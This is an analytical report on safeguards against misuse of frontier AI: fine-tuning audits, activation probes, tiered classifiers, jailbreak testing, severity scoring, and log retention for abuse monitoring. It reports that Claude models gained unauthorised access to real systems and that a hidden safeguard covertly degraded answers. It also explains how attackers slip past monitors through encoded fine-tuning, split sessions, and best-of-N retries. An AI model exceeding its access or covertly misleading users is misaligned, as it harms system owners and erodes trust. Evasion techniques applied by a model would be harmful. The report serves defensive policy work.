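A provider can also change the training method so that the model is less likely to learn harmful behaviour from a customer's data. This applies to all customers and flags none of them, so it produces no false positives, but it can make the model worse at the customer's task.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, built a defence of this kind around attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much weight each word gives to other words. Many heads put a large share of their weight on a single word or symbol, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For each head *h*, the researchers measured the average weight on the sink while the model processed harmful answers, and again while it processed refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

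*d*ₕ = (weight on the sink with harmful answers) − (weight on the sink with refusals)

About half the heads had a positive divergence. When the researchers raised the share of harmful training examples from none to half, the number of positive heads in one set of tests rose from 553 to 580. They took this as a sign that those heads help the model learn harmful behaviour. Their defence therefore adds a penalty to the usual measure of error that training tries to reduce:

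total = ordinary error + λ × average of max(0, *d*ₕ) over all heads

A head adds to the penalty only if its divergence is positive, and a larger divergence adds more. The number λ sets how much weight the penalty has relative to learning the customer's task.

Compared with six earlier defences, the method reduced the rate of harmful answers by an average of 5.5% to 11.4%, depending on the defence, and left accuracy on the customer's task about the same. Why it works is less certain. Liu and colleagues also switched heads off to test their theory, but they report in one sentence that switching off the positive heads made the model more harmful, which is the opposite of what they argue in the rest of the paper and is probably a slip.

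The experiments also covered an easier problem than the one Egler and colleagues studied. The training sets mixed ordinary examples with openly harmful ones, many of which a good data filter might have caught. The models were small and open, with 8 to 14 billion weights. It is not known whether the penalty would work against data that looks harmless, or in a model the size of GPT-5.

### Testing the finished model

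Microsoft tests each finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. A customer who pauses a job must wait for the same kind of test before using the partly trained version. But a fixed set of test questions can miss a great deal, because some altered models behave well under ordinary questioning.

Egler and colleagues tried replacing the fixed test with an AI agent. They gave it the training data, the original model and the tuned model, and asked it to look for evidence of harm and rate the job's risk from 0 to 10. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, without special training for the task. They did not use the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.

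The researchers fine-tuned thirteen models through OpenAI's service, using versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight reproduced published attacks, and the researchers confirmed that each attack worked. The other five were benign. Two of these were trained on general sets of instructions and answers, one on data about proteins and disease, one on Kashmiri text, and one on insecure code written for teaching.

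The auditor could use up to six tools:

- reading individual training examples;
- getting a summary of the whole dataset, which another model prepared in blocks of 100 examples;
- putting the same question to the original and the tuned model;
- running a standard test of 330 harmful requests;
- running a version of that test adapted to what it had found in the data;
- writing and running short programs.

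The researchers audited each of the thirteen models 20 times with each combination of tools, giving 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign models per combination. They ran more than 1,400 audits in total. A job counted as flagged if its score reached a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also lets more attacks through, so the researchers reported the share of attacks detected at several false-positive rates.

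| Tools | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
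| Training data, questions, adapted test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor's best detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 56.2%, with the fullest set of tools. At that setting it detected each of the eight attacks at least once and could often explain how an attack was meant to work. It did worst on an attack whose training data contained no visible hint of its purpose.

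Giving an auditor more tools did not always help, because an auditor that can probe a model more thoroughly also finds more faults in harmless models. Some of these faults are real, since even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. The Kashmiri model, for example, occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request, although its answers were of little use.

The 1% figure rests on very little evidence, a single false alarm in 100 benign audits. If the researchers had raised the threshold enough to clear that audit, the number of attacks detected would have fallen from about 90 of 160 to about 10. One error in 100 is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 5%. The 100 audits covered only five models, twenty times each, so they reflect little of the variety of jobs that real customers submit.

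The auditor gave high risk scores to the benign model trained on proteins and disease because it mistook the training data for false medical information. A drug company might therefore be flagged every time it trained a new version of its model.

In a more elaborate arrangement, ten auditors each examined a job, and a lead auditor read their conclusions and investigated further. Using only the training data and questions put to both models, this group detected 49.4% of attacks without flagging any benign model, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, under 1% of the average $120 the researchers paid per fine-tuning job. The group would cost at least ten times as much per job, still much less than the training itself.

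These results may understate how well a provider could screen fine-tuning today, since models have improved greatly since Claude Sonnet 4 and a current one might be a better auditor. But the study covered only supervised fine-tuning. Microsoft offers GPT-5 only with reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer supplies tasks and a way of grading them, so the auditor would have different material to examine. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract their auditor with misleading training data, but thought a more skilled attacker might succeed.

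### Watching later use

A hosted model stays on the provider's servers after fine-tuning, so the provider can keep checking the requests the model receives. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tests a monitor that reads the fine-tuned model's internal activity instead of its words. The monitor is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside one layer of the model to estimate how likely a request is to be harmful, and it adds very little computation.

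The researchers concentrated on attacks in which the user and the tuned model exchange encoded messages. These messages don't look suspicious to a person or trigger an ordinary filter, but the model has to decode a request to answer it, and the probe can detect that. The probe identified harmful requests with over 99% accuracy, even in types of encoding that were absent from its training. At any given rate of false positives, it caught more harmful requests than either a separate AI model that read the requests or the tuned model checking its own input.

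The 99% and the 56% that Egler and colleagues reported measure different things. Youstra and colleagues judged individual requests within one family of attacks, whereas Egler and colleagues judged whole fine-tuning jobs across several families before anyone had used the models. The probe's designers describe its false positives as "low to moderate". On a service that handles a million requests a day, even a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 harmless requests daily. The designers had not tested the probe against some other known attacks.

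An audit might stop an attacker's model before release, and a probe might catch some of what the audit missed. Nobody has yet measured how well the two methods work together, and their combined detection rate can't be calculated from their separate rates alone, because an attack that is hard for one to detect may also be hard for the other.

### How many flags would be right

To judge how far to trust a flag, a provider needs to know both the detection rate and the base rate, which is the share of all jobs that are malicious.

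Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are malicious. At the rates Egler and colleagues reported, the auditor would catch 56.2% of the 10, or about 6. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. Only about 5% of the roughly 106 flags would be correct, and about 4 malicious jobs would get through.

The real base rate is unknown. No provider is known to have published one, and a provider can count only the attacks it detects. The result changes greatly with the assumption:

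| Malicious jobs in 10,000 | Caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% |

Most flags would be right only if more than about 1 job in 57 were malicious. That rate seems high for a service whose customers are mostly businesses with paid accounts, though it might be realistic for a free service that anyone could join under a false name. If vetting customers keeps out most attackers, the provider is safer, but a larger share of the remaining flags will fall on honest customers.

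The false-positive rate matters as much as the base rate. If the true false-positive rate were 5%, which is possible given the small sample, the auditor would wrongly flag about 500 of the 10,000 jobs, and only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

At these rates, automatic rejection would be hard to defend because it would turn away about 18 honest customers for every attacker. A provider could instead have a person review flagged jobs. At two hours per review, 106 flags would take about 210 hours, or 35 hours for each attack found. A company with 10,000 paying customers and serious concerns about misuse could afford that. Auditing the flagged jobs a second time would be cheaper, but it would clear honest customers only if the first audit's errors were random. The protein model's high scores suggest that the errors are partly systematic, so the drug company would probably fail both audits.

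### Grading help by risk

Developers grant access to security work in tiers, so they could in principle also give less fine-tuning help with more dangerous tasks. As of December 2026, no developer or government appears to have such a scheme.

Shevlane proposed fine-tuning at arm's length but did not set out fixed grades of risk. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set a threshold for retraining open-weight models in private, based on the amount of computation rather than risk. Egler and colleagues had their auditor place finished fine-tuning jobs in five bands, from minimal to critical risk, but used the scores only to classify jobs as adversarial or benign.

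Microsoft has the closest thing to a graded system now in operation. Azure customers can fine-tune older models but need approval for GPT-5, and Frontier Tuning began with Microsoft engineers involved. These requirements depend on the model and the service. A florist and a virus laboratory would start with the same form to fine-tune GPT-4.1, and the scan of their training data is the first check that might distinguish them.

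## How classifiers separate the tiers in real time

A provider screens a fine-tuning job once but must check every request to a general-purpose model. Anthropic's classifiers do this while the model is working, and they account for most of the difference between Fable and Mythos.

### One request from two accounts

Suppose a tester at a bank has copied the bank's payroll website to a test server. She asks Claude Fable to try to break into the copy and report how far it gets.

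Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes two checks. The first is a probe that screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, like the probe researchers tried on fine-tuned models. If it flags a conversation, a separate language model reads the conversation and decides whether to block it, taking the probe's result into account.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research behind this design, found that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers, so one is more likely to catch what the other misses. The researchers set each system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so that none could look better just by blocking more. The order of the checks still matters because the second classifier never checks what the probe lets through.

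Fable's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, so they should stop the tester's request. Anthropic notifies her and passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. For most people, a false positive means a somewhat worse answer instead of none. The tester may get less help than that, since Anthropic also blocks exploiting flaws by default on its Opus models.

The block can come late in a task. In a test of exploit writing, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic had trained the classifiers mainly on long tasks of this kind, which it considers the most likely route to widespread abuse. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, but did not report how much of each exploit the model had finished before the classifiers flagged it.

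At launch, one of Anthropic's safeguards covertly made the model less useful to people who seemed to be building a competing frontier model, iTnews reported. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic responded the next day by replacing the hidden change with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

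Now suppose the bank has Red Team Access, and the tester sends the same words to Mythos from the approved workspace. This time the classifiers should let the request through, because the bank's tier covers penetration tests. Anthropic published the categories that its classifiers use in July 2026:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
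| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, password attacks | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to a break-in | Allow |

Approval mainly opens the second category, because an approved account gives Anthropic some of the information about the requester that the text lacks.

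OpenAI also promises approved customers fewer classifier refusals. In May, it showed that a request for an exploit from an ordinary account could lead to either a notice that the system had flagged the chat or a refusal written by the model itself. Relaxing the classifiers removes only the notice, which is why Daybreak Blue made so little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The safety margin

Requests about computer security range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. Anthropic blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests as well as some that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks the safety margin.

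Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. At first it blocked almost everything in biology. The Understanding AI article reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release triggered a switch to the weaker model.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak achieves, because getting past the classifiers does not necessarily produce a dangerous answer. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

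The Amazon finding that led to the June order fits that group only loosely. In one case the model had written exploit code, and Anthropic itself lists exploit development under high-risk dual use. The company's better argument is that much weaker models could write the same code. That argument is about how much the answer helps an attacker, and it would hold whether or not the request fell inside the margin.

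A margin also offers little protection against a jailbreak that defeats the classifiers altogether, because nothing then stops the user during the harmless requests that come first. Anthropic relies on other safeguards for that case, including the model's own refusals and reviews of usage patterns.

### What a stricter setting costs

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a model receives one million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the developer can choose between two settings.

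| Invented figures | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 20,000 | about 80,000 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 4.5% | 1.2% |

The strict setting stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks 60,000 more harmless ones, or 1,500 for each additional harmful request it stops. That is probably worthwhile if any of the harmful requests could lead to an attack on a hospital, but it isn't if they are for help with petty vandalism. A fallback model makes the strict setting easier to justify, since most of the 60,000 harmless requests still get an answer.

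For vetted customers, if only 10 of their million requests are harmful and the error rates stay the same, the strict setting would stop less than one extra harmful request while still adding about 60,000 false positives. In practice it would probably add more, because security professionals routinely ask about attacks. This is a good argument for looser settings in the higher tiers, provided the vetting keeps attackers out. The argument is weaker if one approved attacker can do much more damage than a member of the public.

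Developers can also improve the classifier itself, which can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic did this for biology in the summer of 2026. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

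### Blocks since June 2026

The first classifiers of this kind had a much narrower job. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where they guarded only against help with chemical weapons. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Fable 5's classifiers cover several whole fields, and Anthropic said at launch that they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Its later figures are mostly comparisons with an earlier version:

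| Date in 2026 | Change | Result reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | New security classifier for Fable 5 | Blocks the technique reported in June in over 99% of cases; more false positives in routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Revised biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model over biology |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer security interventions per session in Claude Code than with Fable 5's previous safeguards |
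| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1: about 60% fewer in security and 40% fewer in biology |

The 99% figure covers a single technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch, so it does not predict how the classifier would do against a new technique. Anthropic gave no number for the false positives the classifier added.

The number of blocks can also fall without the classifier making fewer mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that part of September's improvement came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities. The change permitted requests that the classifier had correctly blocked under the old rule, so blocks would have fallen even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

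The November figures come from early testing in Anthropic's chat, coding and office products. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security. If security and biology accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in security, based on the three percentages. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the release, describes Fable 5.2's security safeguards as similar to those of Opus 5.5. In September, Fable 5.1 still had a wider margin than Opus 5, so a narrower margin may explain some of the latest drop.

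None of these percentages shows how many harmless requests are blocked or how many harmful ones are missed. The launch figure is an average over all users, so a novelist might never see a block while a penetration tester might see one in most sessions. As with fine-tuning attacks, a developer can't easily count the harmful requests it misses. Anthropic keeps most customers' data for 30 days partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives.

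For Fable 5.1, Anthropic did publish tests of both kinds of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's classifiers caught essentially everything in a set of harmful examples. They blocked far fewer ordinary defensive tasks than Fable 5's classifiers had, though more than Opus 5's. But Anthropic drew the examples of vulnerability hunting from traffic that its own monitoring probes had picked up, so those examples could not include anything the probes missed. Another AI model graded them.

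### Tests by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has published the broadest outside evidence. In December 2025 it reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and that protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). However, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, Computer Weekly reported.

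The institute then tested the launch version of Fable 5's security safeguards in June 2026. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got answers to single offensive-security questions, including some about exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The results were interim, and the institute was still adapting its methods. It warned against using the hours spent to compare Fable with other models.

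This result fits poorly with Anthropic's statement three weeks later that all reported jailbreaks were minor. Answers about exploiting flaws seem to go beyond the safety margin, though the institute did not say how useful they were. The result does support Anthropic's narrower claim that nobody had shown a universal jailbreak for long tasks, which matter most in a real attack.

The institute's testers also got further than the public did. By 5 June, people in a bug bounty had made about 100,000 attempts on similar safeguards around Opus 4.8, and only two had succeeded, both on simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable drew 2,000 submissions and no successes. Anthropic noted that participants could not automate their attempts through the API or go back a step after a block. Many failures under those limits are only weak evidence that a skilled team with better tools would also fail.

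Anthropic's internal test was more demanding in this respect, giving an AI attacker up to 400 turns and the freedom to go back. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards. The classifiers clearly make misuse harder, but Anthropic wrote the tasks and built the attacker itself.

Anthropic reported that CAISI's testers judged Fable 5's safeguards favourably, but it gave no figures. The outside testers it named for Fable 5.1's security safeguards were private firms. One of them, Trajectory Labs, worked for about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The British institute was again among the testers of version 5.2, but Help Net Security says only that they tested the underlying model, not that they tested Fable's classifiers.

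### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was, and they had no common measure of severity. Two weeks after the order, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) still described the severity as contested. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed four criteria that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

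| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many different tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
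| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work | Already public |

Under the draft that followed in early July, assessors add up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the resulting level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find or use.

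Capability gain therefore matters most, and it changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this measure the June jailbreak would also score zero if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked. Officials who feared it could unlock more would have scored it higher. The scale would not have settled that dispute, but it would have focused it on something both sides could test: what else the model would do for someone using the jailbreak.

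The framework does not appear to have been finalised. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on the draft on 3 July, and in late November Anthropic still called it an "early draft" on its page. But Anthropic already uses the framework's terms. In September it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. That statement does not rule out a jailbreak rated high, the level below critical.

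Anthropic has also promised to start work on a fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and has opened a channel for reports about Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the channel as unusually open, because anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish the finding once the timing is agreed. But Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and the channel covers only computer security. According to the same article, most other laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

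## Monitoring approved users for drift into operational uplift

Once a developer approves a firm for penetration testing, the developer's classifiers should let the firm's requests for exploits through, so they no longer separate an authorised test from a break-in. The two differ in whose computer the firm attacks and what the owner agreed to, and requests seldom include this information.

An IP address in a request may not show which company's network it refers to. Companies reuse the same private addresses, so 10.0.0.5 can be a file server at the tester's office, at a client's office and at thousands of other companies.

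Some users also deliberately hide what they are doing. They can split a harmful task across several sessions so that each part looks innocent, as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* explains. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A single variation may look like a clumsy question, so a reviewer has to see the series to recognize the attack.

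### From the firm's own server to a stranger's

Suppose the eight-person testing firm in Ohio now has Red Team Access for internal work. On day 1, a tester asks Claude for an exploit against the firm's own file server, which the tier permits.

By day 15 a chain of dental clinics has hired the firm and agreed in writing to a test. The clinics want their report, so the tester sends the same request about their server, although Anthropic has not yet decided on the firm's application to serve clients. The work is probably lawful because the clinics have consented, but it still breaks the programme's terms.

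On day 36, the tester finds a password for the clinics' billing company on the clinics' network. He asks Claude to log in and see which patient records are exposed so he can warn the clinics. The billing company has not agreed to this, so Claude is now helping with a real intrusion, which is operational uplift whatever the tester's motive.

There is nothing to detect on day 1. After that, several things could reveal the drift:

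| | Clinics, day 15 | Billing company, day 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared scope | The firm has approval for internal work only, so any mention of a client points to a breach | Approval for client work would not settle the matter, since the application describes the service and not each target |
| Account and network controls | The account shows who sent the request; the firm must open its outbound connections to the clinics, so the director may notice | The account still shows who; the firm's network shows nothing if the tester connects through the clinics |
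| Stored conversations | May contain the clinics' name | May contain the password and the billing company's name |
| Patterns across sessions | A new target appears | A password from one organisation opens a system at another |
| Human review | A reviewer can ask whether the work is for a client | A reviewer can ask for the billing company's permission |
| Outside reports | Unlikely, because the clinics agreed | The billing company may notice the intrusion and trace it |

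A new target is a weak signal, because testing firms take on new clients all the time. The reused password is a much stronger signal. But if the tester starts a new session and pastes in the password without saying where he found it, a system can detect the reuse only if it kept both sessions.

The usefulness of a network control depends on which connection it covers. OpenAI requires firms to access GPT-6 Cyber from approved internet addresses, which shows that a request came from the firm's office but not which computer the firm then attacked.

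An outside report is the most reliable evidence that a user has misused a model, but it usually arrives later than other evidence. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the security company Mandiant, found that when an outsider told a victim about a break-in, the intruder had typically been inside for 26 days. If the billing company took six weeks to trace the intrusion, Anthropic would already have deleted the conversation, unless Anthropic's systems had flagged it.

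An AI agent told to test the clinics thoroughly could find the password and use it without the tester deciding that it should. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. So a monitor has to watch for drift by the agent as well as by the person who started it.

### Thirty days of conversations

Finding patterns across sessions requires a record of those sessions. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these logs may include requests and answers. Customers it approves for zero data retention can have that content left out of the logs.

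Anthropic also offered zero data retention to businesses, but withdrew it for Mythos-class models, including Fable, from 9 June 2026. It now keeps requests and answers for these models for 30 days. Its staff cannot read them by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. After 30 days Anthropic deletes everything except flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep.

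Under its existing zero-data-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It can therefore see that an account triggers warnings unusually often, but not what the user asked for. This is close to useless for monitoring a penetration-testing firm, because honest testers routinely trigger warnings too.

Anthropic expected the change to be unpopular. It wrote that retention could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

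Many customers accepted the security argument but still could not comply. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A company that lets another vendor hold its data may also have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), the customers objected only to who would do the review. Many already monitor their own staff.

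Testing firms have a further reason to worry, because a month of their conversations amounts to a list of unrepaired weaknesses at every client they worked for, which would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic's limits on access reduce the risk that an employee misuses the list more than the risk that someone steals it or a court demands it.

Help Net Security also noticed that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but gives no argument for 30 days in particular. A shorter period would protect confidentiality better but miss more slow attacks. In the Ohio case, by day 36 Anthropic would have deleted the conversation about the firm's own server but would still have the one it needs, about the clinics.

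### Leaving the data with the customer

In the second half of 2026, both companies began moving the stored conversations out of their own custody. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it as a challenge to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, two weeks later.

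The two work similarly. The customer stores its conversations under its own encryption keys. With Anthropic, the customer stores them in its own cloud account. Automated systems search the conversations for patterns and raise an alert when they find one.

| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days | Storage that the customer controls |
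| What the provider sees | An alert, without the conversations | The type of activity and its severity |
| What the customer sees | An alert with details of the conversations | The full alert |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the alert |
| Status in late 2026 | Early version from 23 November; not generally available in early December | A documented option for approved customers |

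Anthropic's accounts of who gets the alert differ slightly. In September it said flags go directly to the customer. In November Jon Turow, who leads its safeguards for the most capable models, told Metz that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data. He said Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored conversations. Anthropic had not said in September how far back the scans go, and an attacker who knew this could space out his work to avoid detection.

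According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company can use the alert to decide whether to enforce its rules against a customer, who can then appeal and choose to share the conversations. OpenAI may therefore suspend a testing firm without having read what the firm did. This protects confidentiality, but mistakes are likely because such a firm's ordinary work resembles an attack, and the firm can clear itself only by giving up some of that confidentiality.

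OpenAI planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. By late 2026 it required organisations to set up the system before using GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention, so the system was part of at least one live service.

OpenAI can also impose two stricter settings on a particular customer. Under "Private Retention", it stores the content itself, encrypted, and no one reviews it unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which is reserved for severe risks, OpenAI staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest customers but also lets dishonest ones know when to stop.

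Who investigates matters a great deal for the Ohio firm. If the director is honest, she can use an alert about the billing company to stop the tester the same day, and she can judge the case better than Anthropic could because she knows which contracts the firm has signed. If she ordered the intrusion herself, she learns from the alert that someone has noticed. Anthropic designed its system with large banks and other big companies, where the likely culprit is a thief with a stolen password or one rogue employee among thousands, and the company wants to catch him. The system suits a firm of eight people much less well, because the director may have known all along.

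Anthropic's rules partly allow for this, because an exemption from data retention in the security programme covers only internal work. In the Ohio case, the exemption would not extend to the clinics, where Anthropic most needs to see what the firm is doing.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case while the vendor holds the alert. He thinks the design is feasible and the hard part is verification. A customer cannot easily check that the vendor's staff see only the alert, and the vendor cannot check that the customer investigated it. OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide requests from the company even while its computers process them. This would address the customer's concern but make it even harder for the vendor to know whether alerts were investigated.

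Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until its new system is ready. It is therefore serving some of its largest customers without the stored records that it says effective detection needs. It presumably judged that a bank it knows well poses little risk, based mostly on its knowledge of the customer rather than on monitoring.

### Why Amazon Bedrock customers had to wait

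Most members of Anthropic's security programme must accept that a person may review what the automated systems flag. Anthropic says it restricts the programme on Bedrock because Bedrock does not yet support this review.

In early December 2026, the only Bedrock customers who could join were those exempt from data retention, because Bedrock can't meet the retention requirement. This seems backwards, since nobody at Anthropic could read those customers' conversations, while ordinary companies willing to let Anthropic read everything had to wait or use another cloud.

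Bedrock has some human review. To use Fable 5.1 there, a customer must choose a setting that lets Amazon keep requests and answers so that its own staff can review them for safety. Amazon does not require the customer to share them with Anthropic. There seems to be no way for a reviewer to follow up the flags that Anthropic's security programme depends on. Amazon's reviewers would also know less about the firm, because the firm described its work in its application to Anthropic.

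Anthropic plans to open the programme on Bedrock to customers who adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and is working on access for other customers. Amazon's interim offer of Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention lasts until 31 December 2026 and covers internal use only.

### Published cases, and how late detection came

OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian-speaking programmer who split his work on malware across ChatGPT accounts. He hid the malware in a fake tool for video-game players. He opened each account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation about one small improvement to his code, and then abandoned it. Monitoring each account separately would have shown only a programmer fixing a bug. OpenAI connected the accounts and banned them, but some copies of the malware were probably already in circulation.

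In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier to detect this kind of activity, but only after the thefts had happened.

Anthropic detected the case closest to the Ohio firm's in mid-September 2025 and made it public in November. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke the attack into small technical tasks that looked routine. Anthropic noticed the pattern itself, then spent about ten days tracing the group's accounts, banning them and warning the victims. The group had already got into a small number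 of its targets.

Verified identities would make that story harder to tell today, but not impossible, because a group can steal the account of a firm that really does such work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that some recent misuse had involved stolen business credentials, but gave no number and did not say how long the thieves had gone unnoticed. According to Help Net Security, such thieves are hard to spot because each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own.

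These reports are biased because a company can report only what it caught, and it chooses which successes to publish. They are good evidence that monitoring across accounts sometimes works, but they don't show how often it fails. They also mostly concern outsiders who lied to get access. An approved firm that slowly widens its work is a different problem, since its identity is real and much of what it does is legitimate.

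### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of drift by an approved customer comes from cloud computing. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system had been running since 2022. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

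In May 2025, Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. On 25 September, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

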